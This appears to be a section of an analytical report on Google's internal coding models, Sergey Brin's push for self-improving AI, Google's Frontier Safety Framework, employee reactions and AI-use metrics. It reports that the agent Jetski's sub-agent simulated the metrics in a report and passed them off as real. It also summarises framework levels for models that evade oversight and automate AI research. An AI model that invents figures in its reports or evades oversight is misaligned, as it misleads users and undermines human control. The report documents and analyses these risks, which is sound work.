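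Google could also apply what it learned about training data to a public model. This is the best documented route, since Kini and colleagues published the lessons, which are to replay some of the original data, keep to formats the base model already knows, and watch for examples that later impair the model's use of tools. These lessons contain no trade secrets, so nothing would stop Google from using them this way, but it is unknown whether it has. Some would also be of limited use in a public model, because they concern problems that arise when a general model is trained on a huge amount of very uniform text.

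GfG's gain on the open-source bugs in SWE-bench Verified hints that records of how Google's engineers work can teach skills that carry over to code outside Google. If so, Google could look for similar records in public projects. When Singhal and colleagues tried roughly that, however, most of the gain came from records of coding agents.

Google already trains GfG on logs of how engineers react to the model's edits. The more its engineers use agents, the more of this data it collects, which would give the company a reason beyond productivity to press for AI use. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive now at the startup OpenArt AI, argued similarly in the Bloomberg article in The Star that, across the industry, whoever wins at coding this year gets the raw data to win at model capability the next. His view is plausible, but he offered no evidence that Google was pressing for AI use for this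 reason.

A log of an engineer correcting an agent contains the code they were working on, so a public model trained on that log would face the same restriction as GfG. To avoid this, Google would have to remove the code, keep something more abstract, such as which kinds of mistakes agents make, and build matching training tasks from public code. That is conjecture. So is the idea that GfG could write training examples for a public model, which might pass on secrets as well as skills.

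### Gemini for Google and the strike team

The accounts of The Information's report don't name the internally trained models. Gemini for Google is the obvious candidate, since thousands of engineers were already using it and Google had trained it on the same kind of internal data. But the accounts don't show that the strike team was working on it or on a successor.

The two efforts had different aims. Kini and colleagues argue that most engineering in a large company is maintenance, and they chose their data to reflect that. The strike team reportedly focused on long tasks, such as writing new software from scratch. GfG had lost some of its ability at competitive programming, which also involves writing new programs, though in short tasks.

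They may also have needed different data. Kini and colleagues limit their paper to records that people generated and exclude data from agents, including any used in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. Developers commonly use it to train agents for long tasks. If Google was training its internal models this way by 2026, the published account of GfG omits a large part of how they were trained.

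The contrast is only partial, because GfG was already running as a coding agent in the 2025 experiment, and its data included series of changelists from large tasks that took people a long time. The strike team might have been building a new internal model, improving the public Gemini from which the next GfG would branch off, or both. TechRadar assumes that the team's work would be trained on Google's code and so might never reach the public. The Decoder's account is safer because it reports on both the team and the internal models without saying that the team was building those models.

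### Brin's argument for AI that improves itself

Brin wanted the push to do more than help Google catch up with Anthropic. TechRadar quotes The Information as calling the end goal "AI takeoff", meaning AI that can improve itself. The argument is that a strong coding agent, combined with AI that can solve mathematical problems and run experiments, could one day automate the work of AI researchers and engineers on a large scale.

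Much of that work consists of tasks a computer can carry out and check. One example is the search for GfG's data mixture, which involved trial runs on smaller models. An agent could write the code for each run, start it, collect the scores and propose the next mixture. It could be useful without being brilliant, because it could work all night and follow up ideas that no person had time for.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows why Brin wanted coding joined to the other abilities. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

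1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project and an agent does it ten times as fast. The whole project then runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the agent coded instantly, the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast. If AI also did the mathematics and planned and analyzed the experiments, covering 80% of the project at the same tenfold speed, the project would run about 3.6 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the project can go.

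Computing power is likely to be a large part of that remainder. A training run takes just as long on the same chips whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Agents also use chips, and the capacity limits that a former employee described to Bloomberg suggest that Google had few to spare. OpenAI also had to choose how to use its computing power, and had recently shut down its video generator Sora to free capacity for other models, according to The Decoder.

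Better code also can't speed up some experiments. The fault in GfG's token routing appeared only well into the run, and the harm from the invented reasoning examples appeared only after post-training. An agent might have diagnosed either problem faster once it was visible, but it would still have had to wait for the problem to appear.

Then people have to check the results, and reviewers were already the bottleneck in the JUnit migration. AI can help with review, but if the same kind of model writes and approves the code, the review may miss mistakes that the model tends to make. Bloomberg's sources described a clash inside Google between AI researchers who wanted to move as fast as possible and senior engineers with exacting standards for code.

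In Brin's favour, better AI could shrink the slow part, which Amdahl's formula treats as fixed. It could choose more informative experiments or make training programs waste less computing time. ECO, Google's tool for finding inefficient code, already reduces wasted computing time in ordinary software.

Even so, faster research doesn't necessarily lead to a takeoff. Suppose one model lets Google work 20% faster on the next, that model adds a further 10%, the one after it 5%, and so on. Google's speed would level off at just under one and a half times the original. A takeoff requires gains that don't shrink like this, and the press accounts of Brin's memo contain no argument that they won't. His case is a good reason to expect faster AI research, but a much weaker reason to expect AI that keeps accelerating its own development.

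### Who checks a model that only employees use

On 17 April 2026, three days before The Information's report, Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks from AI. The framework treats automated AI research as a danger to manage and sets capability levels at which a model needs extra protection. Three of these levels concern AI research and loss of control.

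| Level | When a model reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its seriously undermining human control | No fixed level |
| Acceleration of AI research | People have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with the historical rate | 3 |
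| Automation of AI research | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND and concern the theft of a model's parameters. Google writes that someone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model at the automation level might soon reach much more powerful ones, and that this "could be catastrophic" if no effective defence existed. Brin was aiming for similarly rapid progress, but under Google's control.

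For most dangers in the framework, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, deployment safeguards apply only when Google releases a model to outsiders. Google considers background checks and limits on access sufficient for its own staff. But once a model has reached any of the three levels in the table, Google may not put it to "high-risk" internal use until a company governance body has accepted the remaining risk. For acceleration and automation, that body must also have a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptably low.

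High-risk use means use that could lead to severe harm, and Google's examples are building internal security systems and automating AI research. The engineer on the travel page could presumably keep using a model at one of these levels without such a review, but a Gemini engineer whose agent designs and runs training experiments could not. Google DeepMind's (2025) September announcement of the previous version referred to "large-scale internal deployments", which sounds more like GfG with its 29,000 users. The current definition depends on what employees do with the model, regardless of how many use it.

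The rule has a gap for a model like GfG. It takes effect when a model reaches one of the levels, but the framework commits Google to a full assessment of a new model's capabilities only before its first release outside the company. GfG has no such release. Google treats versions from the same basic training run as one model, so its assessment of the public Gemini may also cover GfG. It also checks new versions for large gains in capability and says that it may test more often. Google could close the gap under these rules, but they don't clearly require it to. They also exempt further development of a model from the deployment review.

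The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, gives Google's most direct answer so far on automated research. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated with people still involved. This is what Amdahl's law predicts for this stage, and it suggests that the takeoff had not begun half a year after Brin's memo. However, Google was judging its own work, and its Frontier Safety Framework allows it to rely on internal information about its rate of progress, which outsiders cannot see. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the policy, welcomed the new version overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The October findings also concern Argon, and Google released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu,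 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most powerful models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The act exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so the state may learn how Google rates the risk of its internal models without the public finding out.

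The European Union's AI Act mostly applies once a company places a model on the EU market. Under recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory passages, a company's own model should not count as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Google could argue that GfG fits this description. A regulator could reply that engineers use GfG to write the code of Search and Maps, and that this work is now essential to those products.

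## April to July 2026: How employees responded

In April 2026, Business Insider reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some Google DeepMind employees had recently gained access to Anthropic's Claude for coding. Most of the company could use only Gemini. According to Particle.news' summary of the article, engineers found Claude better than Google's internal tools for some coding work, and teams without it were frustrated. Some staff had AI goals tied to their performance reviews, so managers could end up judging engineers on their use of a tool the engineers considered inferior.

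### Who could use Claude

The DeepMind teams that used Claude Code worked on internal applications and open-source models as well as Gemini, according to the April Bloomberg article in The Star. One former employee said that staff outside DeepMind could request an exception if they could show a business case. 凤凰网's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Business Insider report, adds that some employees had permission to use Claude on high-priority projects.

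Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, made the rules sound looser. According to VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*, he wrote on X that Google employees could "even use" Anthropic's models on Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI models. Both accounts may be accurate, since permission to use Anthropic's models on Vertex need not include permission to use Claude Code. A model on Vertex answers requests from a program, while Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs tests. Osmani also had reason to stress employees' freedom, because he was defending Google against Steve Yegge, a former Google engineer who had publicly said that it lagged in adopting AI.

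Google's main reason for the restriction was security. People Matters reports that Google limited staff to approved internal systems partly to protect sensitive company information. Coding agents need to read code to change it, so an engineer who uses Claude Code on the monorepo may be sending parts of it to a competitor. Those parts could contain the same trade secrets that led Google to keep Gemini for Google (GfG) internal. Security doesn't explain the exceptions well, though, because the teams that build Gemini presumably handle some of Google's most sensitive code.

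Google also has an interest in "dogfooding", or using its own products to improve them, which Business Insider calls a Google strategy. A Google spokesperson told 404 Media (2026) in June that engineers' candid feedback on internal tools was "vital to how we build technology". An engineer who switches to Claude stops reporting Gemini's mistakes. Google also loses her reactions to Gemini's edits, which it records and uses to train GfG.

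Somebody reportedly proposed taking Claude away from everyone because access was unequal. Drecksler (2026), in *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding*, writes that DeepMind objected so strongly that several engineers threatened to leave, but gives no source. Particle.news credits Yegge with an account of internal pushback over equal access and calls his claims unverified. Both are probably describing the same story, which Yegge heard from anonymous employees. He wrote on 20 April that Googlers from several parts of the company had contacted him and were afraid of being identified, according to the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models.

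Nothing suggests that Google acted on the proposal. In September it did the opposite and gave engineers across the company limited access to Claude. The decision would make sense if DeepMind's engineers had threatened to leave, but also if Google had decided that Gemini was not yet good enough for every job.

### Too few chips for the internal tools

Even engineers who were happy with Gemini couldn't always use it. A former employee had already told Bloomberg about capacity limits on the internal coding tools. In May, a second Bloomberg article, published in The Star as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), described how parts of Google compete for computing power. It is about researchers rather than users of coding tools, but both groups depend on Google's supply of chips.

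Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor-processing units (TPUs). DeepMind needs them to train and run models, the search business needs them for its products, and the cloud business rents them to customers. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors". Google had also agreed to share TPUs with Anthropic, which makes the tool that some Google engineers would have preferred to use.

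Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Several of the article's named sources were researchers who had left to found start-ups, so it draws heavily on people for whom the shortage mattered most. Google replied that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving computing power to its top priorities. But chief executive Sundar Pichai had said that the company was "compute constrained in the near term", which makes the former employee's account of the coding tools easier to believe.

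Coding agents make such a shortage worse. Code completion needs one short answer from the model, while an agent repairing a build calls the model again after every search, edit and failed test. If Google moves engineers from completion to agents, as Sergey Brin's memo demanded for complex tasks on Gemini, it needs more chips even with the same number of users. GfG took fewer iterations, which may have eased the load a little. No published figure shows how often or how long engineers had to wait.

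### Faster authors, slower reviewers

When the agents did run, they produced code faster than the rest of the company could handle it. A Google employee told 404 Media that AI had removed the bottleneck in writing code and that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including builds, tests and human review. He said many of his colleagues were concluding that Google had built its infrastructure and engineering culture to be "stable and intentionally slow", and that the pressure to speed up with AI conflicted with this.

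Bloomberg's sources saw much the same conflict between fast-moving AI researchers and stricter senior engineers. The senior engineers have good reason for caution, because a faulty change to a shared library in the monorepo can reach every team that depends on it. A shortcut is much less risky in a script that someone writes for a single experiment and then throws away.

The extra work falls on whoever reviews the code. Suppose an engineer reviews eight changelists a week at half an hour each, or four hours in total. If AI lets her colleagues send her twelve, she needs six hours. If they also haven't read the code closely, they can't explain why it looks the way it does, and each review might take 45 minutes, bringing the total to nine hours. These numbers are invented, but Google has measured part of the effect. Developers who adopted its Transform Code feature submitted more changelists,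 all of which needed review.

The same employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics". The counterfactual is the time a project would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe, so teams estimate it. For a project that took ten days, raising the estimate from fifteen days to thirty increases the reported time saving from a third to two thirds. He said that he could easily have AI generate 100 tasks, but that finishing the job still required people and took as long as ever.

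This is one man's account, but it gives a reason to trust savings less when the people who report them also estimated them, as with the halving of time in the migration of Google's advertising IDs. It doesn't show that any particular figure from Google is inflated.

A second employee complained about the work Google chose to fund, rather than about having to use AI tools. They told 404 Media that AI projects now took priority over everything else. After much back and forth, Google had cancelled a testing project they were supposed to work on and moved them to one about agents. "I have zero motivation," the employee said, adding that they felt burnt out by the constant shifts and were sending out their CV.

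### Memegen

The most widely shared complaints were jokes. Google employees post captioned pictures on an internal message board called Memegen, and 404 Media obtained copies of some that made fun of the company's AI. It published recreations of them to protect its sources. It gave vote counts for these four:

| Posted | Joke | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Somebody happily has AI write "massive changes" while the code's reviewers stare into the distance | More than 160 |
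| 14 May | Jetski admits that it made up the numbers in a report, and the caption thanks it for a "very useful report" | More than 400 |
| 19 May | Google's annual I/O conference "announces entirely new ways to slop" | More than 100 |
| 19 May | On stage, AI writes an operating system; on the employee's own screen, it "invents fake proto fields" | More than 50 |

The Jetski picture is a screenshot of a real exchange in which an employee asked Jetski where the metrics in a report came from. Jetski answered that a "secondary sub-agent", a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, had simulated them instead of taking them from live systems. This kind of fault is more dangerous than importing a library that doesn't exist, which causes a failure as soon as somebody builds the code. An invented number looks just like a real one, and this employee found out only by asking.

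The "fake proto fields" are closer to the mistakes that GfG's training was supposed to reduce. Google's programs exchange data in structured records called protocol buffers, and a proto field is one named item in such a record. A model that doesn't know the record may guess a plausible field name, just as it may guess a library's path. But 404 Media doesn't report which model Jetski was running, so the joke can't show whether the training had failed.

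The 400 votes are equal to about 1% of the more than 40,000 software engineers who, according to Osmani, used coding agents every week. Voters may have had the same trouble with Jetski or just found the picture funny. Memes on the board also tend to be about failures, since an agent that fixes a build without trouble gives employees little to joke about. 404 Media saw dozens of such memes but could not confirm the total. One employee estimated that between the high hundreds and the thousands had appeared in the past year, with peaks when Google announced products, updated models or had trouble with Jetski.

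The memes are good evidence that these faults occurred and that many employees recognised the jokes, but not of how often the tools failed or whether most engineers would rather work without them. Measuring opinion across the company would require a representative survey of staff, and none of the press reports from these months cites one.

A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encouraged engineers to "vigorously test and critique" its internal tools and used their feedback to improve the tools. The spokesperson also described AI coding models as an aid to developers and said it was "critical that we maintain humans in the loop". After the article appeared, Google asked 404 Media to publish a slightly different version of the statement, without the phrase about humans in the loop, according to a note by 404 Media reporter Emanuel Maiberg that Willison (2026) quoted on 4 June.

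Neither Maiberg's note nor Willison's post gives Google's reason for the edit. Google may want agents to do more on their own, and so may not have wanted to be on record calling human involvement critical. But it was still telling the public that engineers approved its AI-generated code, and the edit alone is weak evidence that it meant to stop requiring their approval.

### Engineers who liked the tools

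Many developers used Google's AI tools with no sign that they had been forced to. Kini and colleagues report that tens of thousands use Smart Paste every day. Some found unintended uses for it, such as translating code by pasting it into a file written in another programming language, or making a series of similar changes by pasting the same code repeatedly. Developers who only wanted to satisfy a manager probably would not have worked out these uses.

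Developers accepted 35,000 Transform Code suggestions a week, 70% of what it offered. Both features are easy to ignore when they aren't helpful. They are also much more limited than the agents that Google was pressing engineers to use in 2026, so the agents weren't necessarily as popular.

The best evidence of enthusiasm for agents comes from the GfG experiment of September 2025, when some developers in the control group looked for ways to get their old model back. They did so unprompted, which makes this stronger evidence than answers to a reporter's questions. But they were choosing between two versions of Gemini, so this shows that they preferred GfG to the ordinary model, not how they felt about being told to use AI.

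Other engineers defended the tools in public. Jaana Dogan, a software engineer at Google, wrote that everyone she worked with used Antigravity "like every second of the day", according to VentureBeat. Paige Bailey, an engineering lead at DeepMind, wrote that teams had agents "running 24/7". Dogan had also praised a competitor's product. In January, PPC Land reported, she called Claude Code "impressive work" and said that she was excited and more motivated to "push us all forward".

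But Dogan could speak only for the people around her, and engineers who write about AI in public probably have unusually keen colleagues. They also wrote under their own names, and employees risk little by praising their company's tools. The critics mostly spoke anonymously, and people who contact a reporter are probably unhappier than average. Other engineers use the tools when they help but have never posted about them or spoken to a journalist. Osmani's weekly figure probably includes many of them, but it doesn't distinguish people who chose to use an agent from those who had a goal to meet.

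### Low morale at DeepMind

In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* reported that poor morale at DeepMind was contributing to delays in releasing new models. Of the half a dozen current and former employees Axios spoke to, some linked the low morale to an April agreement that lets the US military use Google's models, and others to feeling a step behind competitors. One employee who had worked on training models said that Google had neglected coding agents while it defended its search business against ChatGPT.

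Three current DeepMind employees and one former employee gave a similar account in August in Nolan's (2026) *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. An engineer who had long worked 60-hour weeks said that people were pushing themselves hard because they felt they had to catch up, and that some burned out. Google's spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve in coding and agents. On the workload, Google replied that competition in AI was fierce and noted that some of its researchers had spoken enthusiastically in public about their work.

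The two articles rely on about ten people at most, fewer if some spoke to both outlets. Neither reports that anyone blamed the low morale on having to use AI tools. If anything, the weakness in coding came first. It discouraged some staff and was also why Brin wanted Gemini's engineers to use agents. The articles are therefore poor evidence of how engineers felt about the requirements, especially outside DeepMind.

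Google disputed that morale was holding back its models. It told Axios that a smaller share of its AI specialists had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accepted it. In June, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told Semafor that Google won its "fair share of the top talent". Google's figures are evidence against a mass exodus, but they don't reflect how important each departing employee was. John Jumper, the Nobel laureate who was reportedly working on AI coding in April, left for Anthropic in June and counts the same as anyone else who left. The figures also don't measure morale among those who stayed.

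### What the unions asked for

Unions at Google were campaigning in these months, but their reported demands did not mention compulsory AI use. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents employees and contractors in the United States and Canada, wanted better protection against layoffs. In a February statement on voluntary exit packages, it also called for "no GRAD quotas" (Alphabet Workers Union, 2026). GRAD is the performance review process in which some managers counted AI use. The union was objecting to performance ratings that, according to the workers, depend on quotas rather than individual merit, not to the quotas for AI use that some sales staff described.

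On 16 July, the union delivered a petition with these demands and more than 4,500 signatures to Pichai's office, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google Workers Demand Layoff Protections as AI Spending Rises* (2026). The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* describes the campaign as less about resisting AI than about who bears its costs. At the time of the rally, the software engineer Nobel Barakat spoke of "worried people, grateful to still have a job", Quartz (2026) reported. Employees who fear losing their jobs may be less willing to object when a manager tells them to use an AI tool, which is another reason not to take silence for approval.

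In May, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, which would represent about 1,000 staff. Their demands concerned military contracts, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), and included an independent ethics body and the right to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons. It is not clear that this right would let a researcher refuse to use a coding agent.

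None of the union demands or employee complaints in these reports concerns Google's use of work records to train GfG. Engineers may not have minded, or may not have known the details. Google said publicly in 2023 that it trained models on its engineering logs, but the paper that lists search queries and opened documents among the training data did not come out until May 2026.

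## April to October 2026: What counts of AI use measure

On 13 April 2026 Steve Yegge published a post about a friend who had been a technology director at Google for about 20 years. After talking to him, Yegge concluded that Google's engineers had taken up AI no faster than those at John Deere, the tractor company. In the post, which Willison quotes, he wrote that at Google, as across most of the industry, 20% of engineers used coding agents heavily, 20% refused AI outright, and the other 60% still used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, or a similar chat tool. He added that the industry had barely hired for more than 18 months, so nobody was arriving from outside to tell Google how far behind it was.

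Addy Osmani replied on Google's behalf that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agentic coding every week. Demis Hassabis called the post "completely false" and suggested that Yegge's friend "do some actual work". A week later, Yegge reported that the Googlers who had since written to him broadly confirmed what he had said.

### Why both claims could be true

Yegge was describing how intensively engineers use AI, but Osmani's count presumably includes anyone who used an agent at least once in a week. An engineer who asks an agent for one small fix would then count the same as one who keeps several agents running all day.

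Osmani didn't say how many software engineers Google has, but the company's 2024 study of Transform Code covered about 54,000 developers, which gives a rough estimate. By Yegge's percentages, 10,800 of them would be heavy users, 32,400 light users and 10,800 refusers. Osmani's figure of 40,000 is consistent with those percentages if all of the heavy users and about 90% of the light users give an agent at least one job a week. If Google has more than 54,000 software engineers, a smaller share of the light users would be enough to reach 40,000.

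Editors like Cursor can also run agents, so Osmani's count could easily include people Yegge would call light users. The two claims conflict only if those light users hardly ever use agents. The 40,000 would then be a fifth of Google's software engineers, implying an implausible total of 200,000.

Neither man's evidence is strong. Yegge relied on one friend's impression and on people who chose to write to him. His percentages are round and supposedly the same nearly everywhere, so they look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. Osmani's figure probably comes from Google's logs, but he didn't define "agentic coding". A breakdown of how many days a week engineers use agents, and for what share of their changelists, would do much to settle the matter.

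### From 25% to 75% of new code

Nine days after Yegge's post, Sundar Pichai said that AI now generated 75% of Google's new code. The company had been publishing this share since October 2024, when it was more than 25% (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*).

| Date | AI share of new code | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | Pichai |
| April 2025 | Around 30% | Pichai |
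| Autumn 2025 | 50% | Pichai, looking back in April 2026 |
| 4 February 2026 | About 50% | Anat Ashkenazi |
| 22 April 2026 | 75% | Pichai |

The April 2025 figure comes from *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026), and the autumn figure from *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026). *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New* (Tech4Gamers, 2026) compares February with April and finds a rise of 25 percentage points in two months, but the rise was probably slower. If the share had already reached 50% in the autumn, Ashkenazi may have been repeating an older number in February, and the rise took about half a year.

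Google doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. On 21 October, EconoTimes still used the April figure in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The next day, Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* that Pichai thought the percentage was no longer relevant and that Google was now tracking productivity and quality.

### What counts as AI-written

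Google describes the 75% as code that AI generated and engineers approved. This leaves open how it counts a function that an agent drafted and an engineer half rewrote. Pichai was even less precise in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that around 30% of code "now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is", according to a transcript on Amplenote.

Google's public figure for the AI share of its code probably included pasted code in the total in April 2025. Pichai's figure for that month was close to the share that Tabachnyk and colleagues had measured a month earlier with most pasted code included in the total, and less than half the share they measured without it. Agents have since begun to write whole files, and Google may have changed its method.

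Comparisons with other companies are even less certain, because each company counts something different. Most of the figures below come from Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. The last is from a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code.

| Company or survey | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20% to 30% | Code in some projects |
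| Snap, April 2026 | At least 65% | New code |
| Meta, target for some groups, late 2025 | 55% | Code changes made with an agent's help |
| Meta, target for some teams, first half of 2026 | 65% | Engineers who use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit |
| Sonar, for 2025 | 42% | Code that AI generated or "significantly assisted", by respondents' own estimates |

Semafor writes that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's. But if 65% of a team's engineers used AI for just over 75% of their code and the rest didn't use AI, it would write only about 49% of the team's code (0.65 × 0.75), assuming everyone wrote the same amount.

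Even with a clear definition, the share says little about output. Take the engineer who fixed the travel page's prices, and suppose that she finishes two features a week:

| Week | Lines by hand | Lines by AI | AI share | Features finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 750 | 250 | 25% | 2 |
| AI takes over most of the typing | 250 | 750 | 75% | 2 |
| AI writes longer code for its part | 750 | 2,250 | 75% | 2 |

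In the second row, AI has saved her some typing, but she spends that time describing the task and checking the result. In the third, she types as much as before, and the share has tripled only because the AI uses nine lines where one would do. The company also has 2,000 extra lines to maintain. The share can also stay flat while output rises, as when she and the AI both write twice as much useful code.

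### Engineering hours gained

Pichai told Fridman that the most important metric was how much AI had increased the company's engineering velocity. Google expresses this as engineering hours gained. On a page about how its employees use AI, Google gives an estimated 10% increase in velocity alongside an AI share of 30%. At that rate, an engineer does 44 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week.

The two numbers are compatible, because engineers do much besides writing code. If writing code takes up a third of their time and AI does 30% of it without taking any of their time, they save 10% of their hours and can do about 11% more work. This result is close to Google's estimate partly by luck, since that estimate also includes help with reviews, tests and migrations. With a 75% share, the same calculation gives a saving of 25% of their hours, a third of what someone might expect from the 75% figure.

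Using AI to write code also takes time, however. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Google's software delivery research programme DORA, describes engineers who use the time they save to write prompts and check the output, and notes that authors often save time by leaving more work for reviewers. Suppose AI saves an author four hours of writing on a changelist, but she spends an hour and a half checking the code, and her reviewer needs an extra hour. Google saves an hour and a half overall, but it would record four hours if it asked only the author about her writing time.

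Hours gained are therefore a better measure than the AI share, but they are harder to obtain because someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. A Google employee had already described pressure to inflate such estimates.

Google's executives also cite much larger gains on single projects. Pichai said in April that agents and engineers together had finished a complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on the Chrome browser was on track to compress a two-year timeline into three months. The Chrome figure is a forecast, and he chose both examples. Semafor called his claims about such timelines "pretty impossible to fact-check". Even if the claims are true, these gains could add little to the company's total. If such work made up 5% of all engineering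 hours, doing it eight times as fast would save about 4.4% of all hours.

### Tokens as a target

Employees can also raise their token counts at will. Suppose an engineer normally uses two million tokens for each finished task. A manager who sees 20 million can guess that she has finished about ten tasks. If the manager then starts ranking engineers by tokens, the engineer can have an agent summarise documents nobody needs and use another 20 million. The count is still accurate, but the manager can no longer infer the number of tasks from it. The rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

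An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that added up token use for more than 85,000 colleagues, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely cites The Information's figure of 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or an average of about 700 million per employee. Those tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices. Gergely assumes that Meta got a discount but thinks it might still have paid more than $100 million.

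Engineers at Meta told him that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and one blamed some service failures on careless AI-written code. Meta took the leaderboard down in April, soon after The Information's report, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. By then, "tokenmaxxing" had become the common name for using AI more than the work requires in order to look productive.

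A long-serving Meta engineer suspected that heavy use had been the real aim, because records of agents at work can help train the next coding model. Raj Gajwani had made a similar argument about the whole industry. But tasks that people invent to use up tokens would make poor training data, since nobody needs the results or checks whether they are right.

Some employees cared more about not being among the lowest users of AI than about being among the highest. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, worried about job security, told Gergely that they asked AI about things they could have looked up faster in the documentation, had it build prototypes they meant to throw away, and used an agent even when they could do the job faster by hand. At Salesforce, a small program on engineers' screens showed their spending on AI tools and the minimum the company expected, then $170. Engineers could also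 look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed for slightly above the average, which pushes the average up. If everyone spends 5% more than last month's average, spending grows by 80% in a year (1.05<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.80) without any extra work getting done.

### Amazon's leaderboard and its October memo

Two people told The Information that Amazon used Clarity, an internal system that also records office attendance, to track how often employees used AI. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers.

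In May, Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) reported that some employees were having agents perform unnecessary tasks to increase their token counts. One employee admitted to 404 Media they had cheated after managers told them they weren't using AI enough. So a leaderboard without prizes can still distort behaviour if employees think their managers are watching.

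Amazon closed its Kirorank leaderboard on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. It told staff that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Amazon's new measure, "normalised deployments", tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). The Miami Herald says it counts AI-assisted code that ships. This measure is harder to inflate than the leaderboard because throwaway prototypes don't ship, but an engineer could still split one change into three or have AI write a line she would otherwise have typed.

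On 27 October, Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers with an introduction by Terk Terkowitz, a vice president and engineer in its stores business. He called counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" and wrote that tokenmaxxing conflicts with frugality, one of the company's principles. He also advised engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current AI tools to document why and tell their manager, because this is "a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*).

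But Amazon kept the metrics. Terkowitz argued that they still correlate well with the results that matter and that engineers can reasonably consider them when thinking about their careers. He asked managers to look at the 10th percentile of AI use to learn what is holding people back, and at the 90th to check whether heavy use brings matching gains in delivery.

This is sensible advice for managers, but engineers still have a reason to inflate their counts, since they have just read that the counts may affect their careers. The claimed correlation is also hard to assess. EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026) points out that Amazon gave no figures for the gains of the teams that had embraced AI most. Those teams may also have started with newer code or more experienced engineers, in which case they would have delivered more anyway.

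These reports of tokenmaxxing concern other companies, but Google had the conditions for it too in spring 2026, with a leaderboard for Jetski and AI goals in some performance reviews. A milder form may have inflated Google's AI share. An engineer whose goals include writing code with AI can have an agent make an edit that she could have typed faster. Some of the rise from 50% to 75% may have come from such edits, but the published figures don't show how much.

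### Output at a company that ordered twice as much

The best evidence on whether output rises under such pressure comes from outside Google. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are much like Google's changelists. Once developers had used AI for about nine months, they were submitting twice as many pull requests, and the share later reverted had not risen.

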